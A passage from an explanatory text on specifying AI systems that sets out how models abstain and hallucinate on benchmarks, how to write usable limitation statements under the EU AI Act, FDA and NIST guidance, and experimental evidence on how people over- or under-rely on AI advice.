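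OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can always abstain. That is true in principle, though testers have to measure whether a model abstains at the right times.

The 2026 paper tested a simple check on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The figures below are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published scores on 4,326 factual questions.

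| Model | Coverage without the check | Error rate among answered | Coverage with the check | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check reduced errors for every model, but it also lowered plain accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a team that judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. It missed many errors because a model can make the same mistake twice, as Kelly and colleagues' repeated runs also showed.

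Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that guessing is no longer rewarded. When they did, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. In this experiment, an instruction of the kind "answer only if you are 90% sure" helped but did not hold the models to the threshold, so adding one to a model's instructions may not be enough to meet a specified limit on wrong answers.

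### Questions that have no answer

A system should abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but also when the question omits information needed to answer it. For example, a user might say that a vet prescribed their dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight and ask how much to give, without saying what the dog weighs. Medical knowledge alone can't determine the dose, so the system should ask for the dog's weight.

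*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions of this sort from 20 datasets. The questions involved unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intentions. The researchers created some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out what was missing or declined to answer, and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

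Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Larger models did little better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step made them worse, even on mathematics, and reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often invented the missing information. Their reasoning sometimes included expressions of doubt that were missing from the final answer.

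The 24% comes from comparing two reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels only 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores do not show how current products perform. The method is still useful. A team can make unanswerable test cases from its own answerable ones by deleting a necessary fact, and it then knows the right response to each.

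When Kirichenko and colleagues used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to describe the situations that call for abstention, the models abstained more often without declining many more answerable questions. The researchers considered this useful but doubted that it gave the models any real ability to reason about uncertainty.

Later work suggests that models already have part of this ability. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved, yet fail to abstain, and proposed a way to correct this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trains the model to state a confidence with each answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which is the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for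 wrong). A model that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so its average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. This training improved both accuracy and calibration.

This reward still does not encourage the model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores slightly more than zero on average, as long as the model reports its confidence as 10%. The method makes the model's stated confidence more reliable, but the product team still has to choose the cut-off below which an answer should not be trusted.

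### Measuring how often a model guesses

Another way to make unanswerable questions is to ask about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 language models on 200 invented species of microbe. The models were told they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6% of responses contained a made-up answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano had the lowest rate, beating the larger GPT-5, so larger models aren't always better at declining to answer.

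Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures guessing on a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It publishes a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

In autumn 2026, this rate differed widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. At medium effort, Carbon's rate is 4%.

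The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, with abstentions making up the rest. It is not the share of the model's answers that are false, which can be much lower for a model that knows a lot. For example, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 50% would be wrong on 10% of all the questions, so 10 of every 90 answers it gave, or 11%, would be false. A model that answered only 10% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 4% would be wrong on 3.6% of the questions and answer just 13.6% of them. About 26% of its answers would be false, more than twice the first model's share despite its lower hallucination rate.

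A model can also get a low rate by declining nearly everything. In an earlier version of *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. The rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. It also doesn't cover false premises or missing context, which AbstentionBench tests.

The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores abstentions. This is the rule with a penalty of 1, so it suits tasks where an answer is worth giving if it is more likely right than wrong. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100. By autumn 2026 the best score was 44. A team would have to recalculate the score with a higher penalty for medical advice, where a wrong answer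 may do far more harm than a right one does good.

Developers' own figures may use different questions and definitions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. The figure for the previous model dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. A buyer who copied "no more than 4% hallucinations" into a contract would also need to specify the test, the formula and the date.

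### What the requirement has to add

A requirement to "abstain when unsure" also needs to specify a fallback that is safe in the time available. For some systems, doing nothing is not safe. When SMIRK's cage rejects a detection, the car carries on as if nobody were there, and the driver gets no warning. A better fallback would be a weaker action, such as the gentle braking at low confidence that Bennaceur and colleagues tried. A chatbot can ask for the missing fact, and the receipt assistant can ask for another photograph. If the fallback is a person, that person needs the time and skill to take over. Adelard points out that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's failures as they emerge.

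The requirement must also limit how often the system abstains, because a system that never answers makes no errors. In the invented receipt table, a cut-off of 95% sends 200 of every 1,000 receipts to a clerk, so a company with 5,000 receipts a day would need people to read 1,000 of them. The abstentions may also fall mostly on one group, such as customers with handwritten receipts, who would wait longer for their money.

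Finally, the check needs its own targets for the share of wrong outputs it must catch and the share of right outputs it may withhold. The 95% cut-off catches 70 of the 90 wrong totals (78%) and withholds 130 of the 910 right ones (14%). Each kind of case should have separate targets. On the verification data, SMIRK's cage rejected 0.02% of correct detections of the woman, 0.3% of the child and 3.8% of the construction worker. A limit of 1% for each kind of pedestrian would have exposed the problem.

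For the receipt assistant, the additions might run:

*The check shall withhold at least 90% of wrong totals and at most 10% of right ones, for each listed kind of receipt. When it withholds a total, the app shall ask once for a new photograph. If the check withholds that reading too, or is not working, the app shall pass the receipt to a clerk, who shall enter the total within one working day. No more than 15% of receipts shall reach a clerk. Each month, staff shall re-read 300 reported totals chosen at random. If any is wrong, or if the share of withheld totals has risen by half, the developers shall review the check.*

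If the assistant misreads 5% of receipts, a check that meets both limits keeps the error rate among reported totals below 0.6%. None of the cut-offs in the invented table would pass, because at 95% the check catches too few wrong totals and at 99% it withholds 46% of the right ones. Withholding more totals would not be enough to meet the clause, so the team would have to improve the check or the receipt reader.

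Testing the check takes more data than testing the assistant, because only wrong totals can show whether the check catches errors. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, testers need it to catch all of at least 29 wrong totals for each kind of receipt. At an error rate of 5%, this takes about 580 receipts of each kind. Once the app is in use, the monthly sample provides some of the same evidence, since 300 correct totals in a row show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. The share of withheld totals is even easier to monitor, because nobody has to know the right answers. A sudden rise often means that the receipts have changed, perhaps because a large shop has started using a new printer.

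## Telling users when not to rely on the output

Automatic checks miss some wrong outputs and cannot detect every condition that the developers have excluded. SMIRK, for example, cannot reliably detect that the object ahead is a person lying on the road. Users therefore need to know when to disregard a system's output. Developers usually tell them in a manual, on a label or in an on-screen message, but often too vaguely for anyone to act on.

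### The four parts of a usable limitation

A usable limitation has four parts:

- **Condition:** the situation in which the output is less reliable.
- **Sign:** something the user can observe, early enough to act, that shows the condition is present.
- **Measured effect:** how much worse the output is, with a figure for comparison, or a plain statement that nobody has tested it.
- **What to do instead:** an action that the user is able to take.

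Imagine that SMIRK were on sale with the notice "SMIRK may not detect all pedestrians. The driver remains responsible at all times." Both sentences would be true, but neither gives a driver a reason to behave differently on one road than on another. A notice about road workers could run:

*Near road works, be ready to brake for people yourself. When you see road-work signs or anyone in work clothes, do not count on SMIRK. In simulator tests, its camera software overlooked a road worker in about 9% of images within 50 metres, compared with less than 1% for a woman and a child. SMIRK does not warn you when it overlooks someone.*

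The actual condition for not relying on SMIRK is that a person looks unlike the people in its training images, but no driver could judge this. Road-work signs are a rough substitute, but a driver sees them well before the last four seconds, when SMIRK acts.

The effect was measured in images rather than failures to brake, which is less satisfactory. SMIRK began to brake in all four simulated drives towards the road worker, but at 95% confidence four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, so the result is of no use to a driver.

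For some conditions there is no figure at all, and the notice should admit it: *SMIRK is not designed to brake for a person sitting or lying on the road, and nobody has tested whether it does. If you see anything low on the road, brake yourself.*

### Rewriting a disclaimer

A model card is a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for medical device manufacturers, includes a completed card for an invented product that screens patients for "Disease X". The software analyses ten seconds of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and reports that the disease either may be present or is unlikely.

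In the invented study of 25,000 patients, 5,000 had the disease and 20,000 did not. The software correctly flagged 4,200 of the patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 84%, and wrongly flagged 3,400 of those without it, so about 55% of the patients it flagged had the disease.

The card advises caution for one group of patients, those under 40. They made up only 10% of participants, which may mean that "the model's performance on that subgroup is not fully characterized". A doctor with a 35-year-old patient can't tell from this whether to trust the result.

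The missing figure is in a table elsewhere in the same document. The software found 84.9% of the under-40s who had the disease, slightly more than the average. The under-40s made up 10% of the 25,000 patients, or 2,500 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, as in the whole study, the margin of error is only about three percentage points. Once the writer includes this result, there is almost no limitation left to state.

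Other conditions matter more. The study excluded people with pacemakers, but the indications for use, which officially define the device's intended patients, do not. The study also included only patients who had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, within 30 days after the ECG, and their doctors presumably had some reason to order it. Yet the card recommends the software for places where heart imaging may not be available, and the disease may be much rarer among the people screened there. If 2% of them had it instead of 20%, only about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

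The card does better with patients at high risk. It states that a negative result for them "should not rule out further non-invasive evaluation", which supplies a condition and an action but no figure. Rewritten in the four-part form, the three limitations are:

| Condition | Sign | Measured effect | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has a pacemaker | The patient's record or the patient's own answer | Untested, because the study left out such patients | Disregard the result and decide about a heart scan without it |
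| The disease is rare among the people screened | Most have come for a routine check and have no symptoms | Not measured; at 2% prevalence, about 9 alarms in 100 would be right, compared with 55 in the study | Tell the patient that the alarm is probably false, and arrange a scan to find out |
| A patient at high risk has a negative result | Symptoms, or a close relative with the disease | The software misses 16 of every 100 people who have the disease | Arrange a scan anyway |

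The card also does not state how often the software shows an error message because a recording has failed its quality checks. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA explains why this rate matters, using two imaginary apps that detect skin disease with the same model. App A rejects more photographs as poor quality than app B does, and many of those it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases, so A will look more accurate. The FDA recommends checking what share of cases the device rejects and recalculating its performance as if it had got all of those cases wrong. If the ECG software rejected 10% of recordings from patients with the disease, counting those recordings as errors would lower its sensitivity from 84% to about 76%.

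### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act will make part of this compulsory in the European Union for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. The provider must supply instructions for use, the document that tells those who deploy a system what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the required contents. Under point 3(b) they include:

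- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested "and which can be expected", with the measure used;
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy;
- circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

The phrase about expected accuracy should discourage flattering figures. In the FDA's example, a table comparing the ECG software with an older product gives the ECG software's sensitivity as 87%. That figure comes from data the developers held back while building the model, but from the same two hospital networks that supplied the training data. The later study in five health systems found 84%, which is a better guide for a new hospital.

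Article 13 covers the four parts of a limitation unevenly. The provider must name the condition, but the wording does not require a sign that the user can observe or a separate accuracy figure for each condition. A statement such as "Accuracy may be lower in poor light" might be enough. The action to take could appear under other points in the article, which require the provider to describe human oversight measures and, where applicable, to help deployers interpret the output.

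The limits also have to reach the person who needs them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In a hospital, the deployer is normally the hospital itself, which has to pass the limits on to its nurses. Someone who uses an AI product at home for personal purposes is not a deployer.

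Providers describe most of the design method in a separate document, the technical documentation they must prepare for the authorities. Annex IV of the Act lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, its architecture and its training data. The documentation must also describe the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups.

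This division suits the two kinds of reader, but it can hide something that users need. For the hospital algorithm that predicted costs in order to find patients who needed help, the Annex IV entry on what the system optimises would have pointed to the problem. The health systems that bought the algorithm would not necessarily have seen it. A design detail belongs in the instructions when it affects when people should rely on the output. In this case, the instructions could have said:

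*The score predicts costs, not illness. At the same score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If a patient has several chronic illnesses but has received little care, judge the need for help from the medical record, whatever the score.*

Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. In July 2026, the EU postponed Article 13 to these dates without changing its wording.

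Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing technical detail, and the law presumes that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers. The Commission cited the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for proposing the postponement in November 2025. Without a standard, each provider has to decide how precisely to describe a "foreseeable circumstance".

### The FDA's draft guidance

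The FDA's draft is more detailed than Article 13, but its recommendations are not binding. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the device and the model in separate sections. The device description covers the intended use, the users and their training, the place of use, and how the output fits into clinical work. The model description covers the architecture, the training method and the choice of thresholds, in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. If a manufacturer replaced the neural network in the ECG software with hand-written rules, it would have to rewrite the model description but could keep most of the device description. The two overlap a little because the device description should also explain how AI helps achieve the intended use.

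The FDA recommends that the label describe all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. It gives the example of a model trained on only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis. This is a good example because the doctor can tell from the output itself when the limitation applies.

The agency also advises manufacturers to put information where people need it, such as on the screen or in an alert, and to check that users can find and apply it. Hospital staff may never have opened the ECG software's manual, but the person making the recording would see an on-screen question about pacemakers.

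Limitations also change after release. The card for the ECG software recommends a one-month trial at each new site, then an automatic performance calculation every six months. That calculation will probably miss many of the most important errors, because patients with a negative result are less likely to have the heart scan that would reveal a mistake. A limitation statement should therefore include its date, the software version and the errors that monitoring can detect.

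The FDA has made finalising the draft a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A place on the priority lists does not guarantee publication, since one of the seven final documents on them is left over from the year before.

### Medical devices that use generative AI

Listing the conditions in which a device works badly is hard if its users can type anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended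 use as a risk.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is an early request for comments, not draft or final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with competing advice.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's suggestion to judge risk on two scales. One is what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own. The other is how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The first scale also affects what a limitation statement can achieve. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis can take a warning into account, but when a device adjusts a drug dose by itself, there may be no one to read the warning before the dose changes. Software that acts on its own therefore has to detect the condition the warning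 would have described, and stop.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people will use it, rather than the general-purpose foundation model it is built on, so the requirement stays on the product's function. But the manufacturer still needs to know the foundation model's weaknesses, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have limited access to this information.

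The FDA's possible remedy is a voluntary file in which the foundation model's developer gives the agency confidential information, perhaps including a model card. With the developer's permission, device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications. This would help the FDA's reviewers but would not necessarily help manufacturers write their instructions, because a company can refer to a confidential file without having read it. Manufacturers would still need to receive any limit that affects users in a form they can publish.

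Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, finds a more basic omission. The paper discusses how to test generative devices but not how to write design inputs, the requirements that a device has to meet, when its outputs vary. Manufacturers are supposed to derive their pass marks from these written inputs. Lenz suggests that the question of how to write them should come before any discussion of risk and testing. The gap also affects limitations, because nobody can measure how far a device falls short of an unwritten requirement.

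### NIST's framework and its revision

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Two entries in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) concern a system's function, method and limits.

Under MAP 2.1, an organisation defines "the specific tasks and methods used to implement the tasks". This clause combines function and method, and its examples are "classifiers, generative models, recommenders". A hospital could write "a classifier" and appear to comply without stating what it wants to classify or why.

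The rest of the framework partly makes up for this. MAP 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the users and the setting. NIST's accompanying advice, *Map*, suggests documenting the task and purpose and looking for alternatives that don't use AI. To do this, an organisation has to describe the purpose in a way that a different method could meet.

Under NIST's MAP 2.2, organisations should document the system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output, with enough information to help them make decisions and act. Whether a stated limitation helps people do this is a better test of it than its length, but NIST does not specify that the statement should include a sign that the limitation applies, a measured effect or an alternative action. MEASURE 1.1 has organisations record the risks that they will not or cannot measure, so they can state there that nobody has tested a particular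 risk.

In December 2026, NIST released a draft of this version's successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). The draft keeps the four main functions (govern, map, measure and manage). A team that cites MAP 2.1 or 2.2 in its documents should record which version it means.

| Source | Where the function goes | Where the method goes | What it covers about limits |
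|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (binding once it applies) | Instructions for use, for deployers | Mostly Annex IV documentation, for authorities | Expected accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it |
| FDA draft (not binding) | Device description | Model description | All known limitations, with performance by patient group, site and equipment |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | MAP 1.1, and again in MAP 2.1 | MAP 2.1, together with the tasks | Knowledge limits, and how people may use and oversee the output |

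The FDA's draft separates function from method most clearly. The AI Act separates them mainly by intended reader, and NIST's MAP 2.1 does not separate them. None of the three requires all four parts of a usable limitation.

### What developers write in practice

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and many developers now attach one to each model they publish. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

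The cards describe the method better than the function because someone who has just trained a model knows how they did it, but needs to run more tests to find out where it fails. However, the cards are now several years old, and few of these developers had a regulator to satisfy.

The companies that make the largest language models publish much longer reports, often called system cards, with their releases. These give a lot of space to safety tests, such as whether a model will help with an attack. The tests are useful to researchers and regulators, but a person with an ordinary task still needs something shorter and more specific to that task.

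What most people see is a line under the chat window along the lines of "AI can make mistakes". It applies equally to every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. The published tests of consistency on easy questions would support something more specific. For Gemini 4 Carbon at its high reasoning setting, a notice might run:

*If you ask about details in a picture, such as how many objects it shows, check the answer yourself. In tests on questions that people find easy, the model's score for getting every version right every time was 70% for pictures, compared with 97.5% for mathematics and rule-following. Asking again is not enough, because the model can repeat the same mistake.*

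The sign is obvious because the user has just supplied a picture. The longer documentation should add that the figures show where the model is weaker, not how often it fails in everyday use.

### Whether long lists protect the provider more than the user

A provider can use a list of limitations to protect itself legally. If the list has a hundred entries, one of them will probably cover whatever goes wrong. The provider can then blame the user for ignoring it, even though the user is unlikely to remember all hundred.

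The FDA's example contains a warning of this kind. Whenever the ECG software finds the disease unlikely, it adds "please use clinical judgment and determine if further evaluation is necessary." In the invented study, 17,400 patients would have had this message, and 800 of them had the disease. Because the warning is the same for all 17,400, it doesn't help the doctor find the 800, but it does make it easier to argue afterwards that the doctor should have found them.

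Some healthcare organisations are resisting that transfer of responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing these organisations are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they are largely right about this, since a doctor sees one patient at a time and cannot measure an error rate. However, a hospital knows things the maker doesn't, such as how common the disease is among its patients, so it can't leave everything to the maker.

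Existing rules limit how far a disclaimer can protect a provider. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the uses the provider describes in its advertising and sales material, so a company can't promise a broad use there and rely on a narrow one in the manual. The provider must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if the instructions forbid it. The FDA warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". ISO 14971, the risk-management standard the agency refers manufacturers to, ranks safety information last among risk controls, after safer design and protective measures.

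The pacemaker limitation shows how to apply that order. The best solution is to test the software on people with pacemakers and improve it if necessary. Until then, the software can ask whether the patient has a pacemaker and withhold the result if so. A warning in the manual is the weakest option, and relying on it is hard to justify when the provider could easily have added the question.

Shortening the list would leave out minor weaknesses that matter to a hospital choosing between products or an investigator after an accident. The AI Act requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", which is difficult in a single text for every reader. The provider can resolve this by keeping a complete list for buyers and technical staff and showing users only the few limitations that should change what they do.

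The provider can choose those few by estimating how many errors each condition causes. If the ECG software screened 1,000 people of whom 2% had the disease, it would raise about 184 alarms, of which 167 would be false. The software also finds slightly fewer cases than average among patients over 79, with a sensitivity of 82.1%. In this hypothetical screening, that would mean less than one extra missed patient per 1,000 people tested. A clinic that screens healthy people should see the warning about false alarms beside each alarm, while the figure for patients over 79 can stay in the complete list.

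## Whether stated limits change how people rely on a system

Even if a clinic puts a warning about false alarms beside every alarm, its doctors may still act on the false ones. Any specification that relies on a person to catch the system's mistakes assumes that the person will notice the warning and act on it. In the relation D, S ⊨ R, that assumption belongs in D, because the software doesn't control how people behave. Borg and colleagues made a similar assumption when they rated a missed pedestrian as more controllable than ghost braking, because the driver can still brake. Researchers can test such assumptions by experiment.

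### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A driver who doesn't brake for a road worker because SMIRK hasn't braked makes an error of omission. Most experiments test only errors of commission.

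The clearest way to measure reliance is to have people answer a question alone, show them the system's advice, and let them answer again. Researchers then count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice:

over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice

under-reliance rate = refusals to switch to right advice ÷ all cases of right advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this method with 400 people. For numerical estimates they also calculated the weight of advice:

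weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 600 beans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

If people can't be expected to know the answers, a first guess means little, so researchers compare people who see the system's answers with people who don't. They need the second group because someone might have reached the same wrong answer without the system.

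### How often professionals follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists, who were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, were correct only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

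Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had AI training and could choose whether to consult a language model, but some received advice containing deliberate errors. The newsletter AI-Rx gives figures that appear to come from this trial: the control group scored 84.9% on average, while the group shown errors scored 14 percentage points lower and got the first-choice diagnosis right 18.3 points less often.

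Physicians can also rely too little on good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of a group of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Under-reliance is one explanation, though some physicians may not have known how to get useful answers from the model.

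### General disclaimers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to false statements from chatbots and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one reviewed study, by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to whether medical students took the model's diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, countermeasures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

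Bo and colleagues found a more favourable result. Their participants attempted two hard logic problems and estimated the number of beans in two jars, with advice that was randomly right or wrong. Some saw a note below the advice that began "Remember to verify this information". On the logic problems, over-reliance was 56% without the note and 44% with it, while under-reliance was 34% without it and 29% with it. The note was the only one of three remedies tested that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did so only on the logic problems. It did not significantly improve the accuracy of final answers on either task.

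These participants saw the note four times in about ten minutes, but someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same line thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. The evidence on medical disclaimers is also mixed. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites work that found little effect, but also a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

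Disclaimers can affect reliance only when they appear, and chatbots include them inconsistently. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of 250 answers to written questions but only 28% of 50 answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert included none with images, but each gave only five such answers, so their true rates could be as high as 45%. Disclaimers were more common with images in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used X-rays of children's hips. The older GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers and Claude in 60.0%.

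Such different questions make a trend hard to identify. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* cites recent studies showing a decline in medical disclaimers but often found disclaimers in its own tests. The use of disclaimers seemed to depend more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint.

Disclaimers may also have little to do with risk. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no linear relation to the share that could cause harm.

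### Warnings about particular weaknesses

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested a more specific kind of warning. The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw a warning on the kinds of case where the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers set the AI's answers so that it was right on 95% of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one set of five difficult cases and 20% of another.

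People who saw the AI's answers with warnings were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. There was no significant difference on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. But the warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the AI's answers alone in any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

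Broken down by kind of case, the results show that people could distinguish two species of woodpecker fairly well by themselves, did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and recovered when they also saw the warning. With fake reviews, the warning did not significantly help on the cases it described. A review is either real or fake, so anyone told that the model is right 20% of the time could do better by choosing the opposite answer, but the participants apparently didn't work this out. A warning for such a task should also state that the opposite answer is usually right.

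Part of the benefit seems to have come from people relying more on the AI when no warning appeared. That was sensible here because the researchers had warned about every weak area, but developers may not know all of their product's weak areas.

### Doubt in words and numbers

A system can also express doubt about an individual answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to different expressions of confidence in a trivia game where they could use a model's answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers beginning "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" 0% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time. Because the wording matters, a specification that requires the system to "express uncertainty" should specify which phrases to use.

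Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. They could search the web, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or the impersonal "It's not clear, but". The researchers placed these phrases at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

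| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |

Expressing doubt in the first person removed roughly half of the harm from wrong answers. It significantly improved accuracy over all eight questions, but impersonal wording did not. The split in the table comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

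These figures also give a rough idea of how accurate the AI must be to help. When it expressed no doubt, its answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points if they were right and lowered it by 31.7 points if they were wrong. The AI would have to be right more than about 75% of the time for people to do better with it than without it. First-person doubt lowers this threshold to about 58%. Both estimates assume that people would respond to each answer in the same way whatever the AI's overall accuracy, which may not be true.

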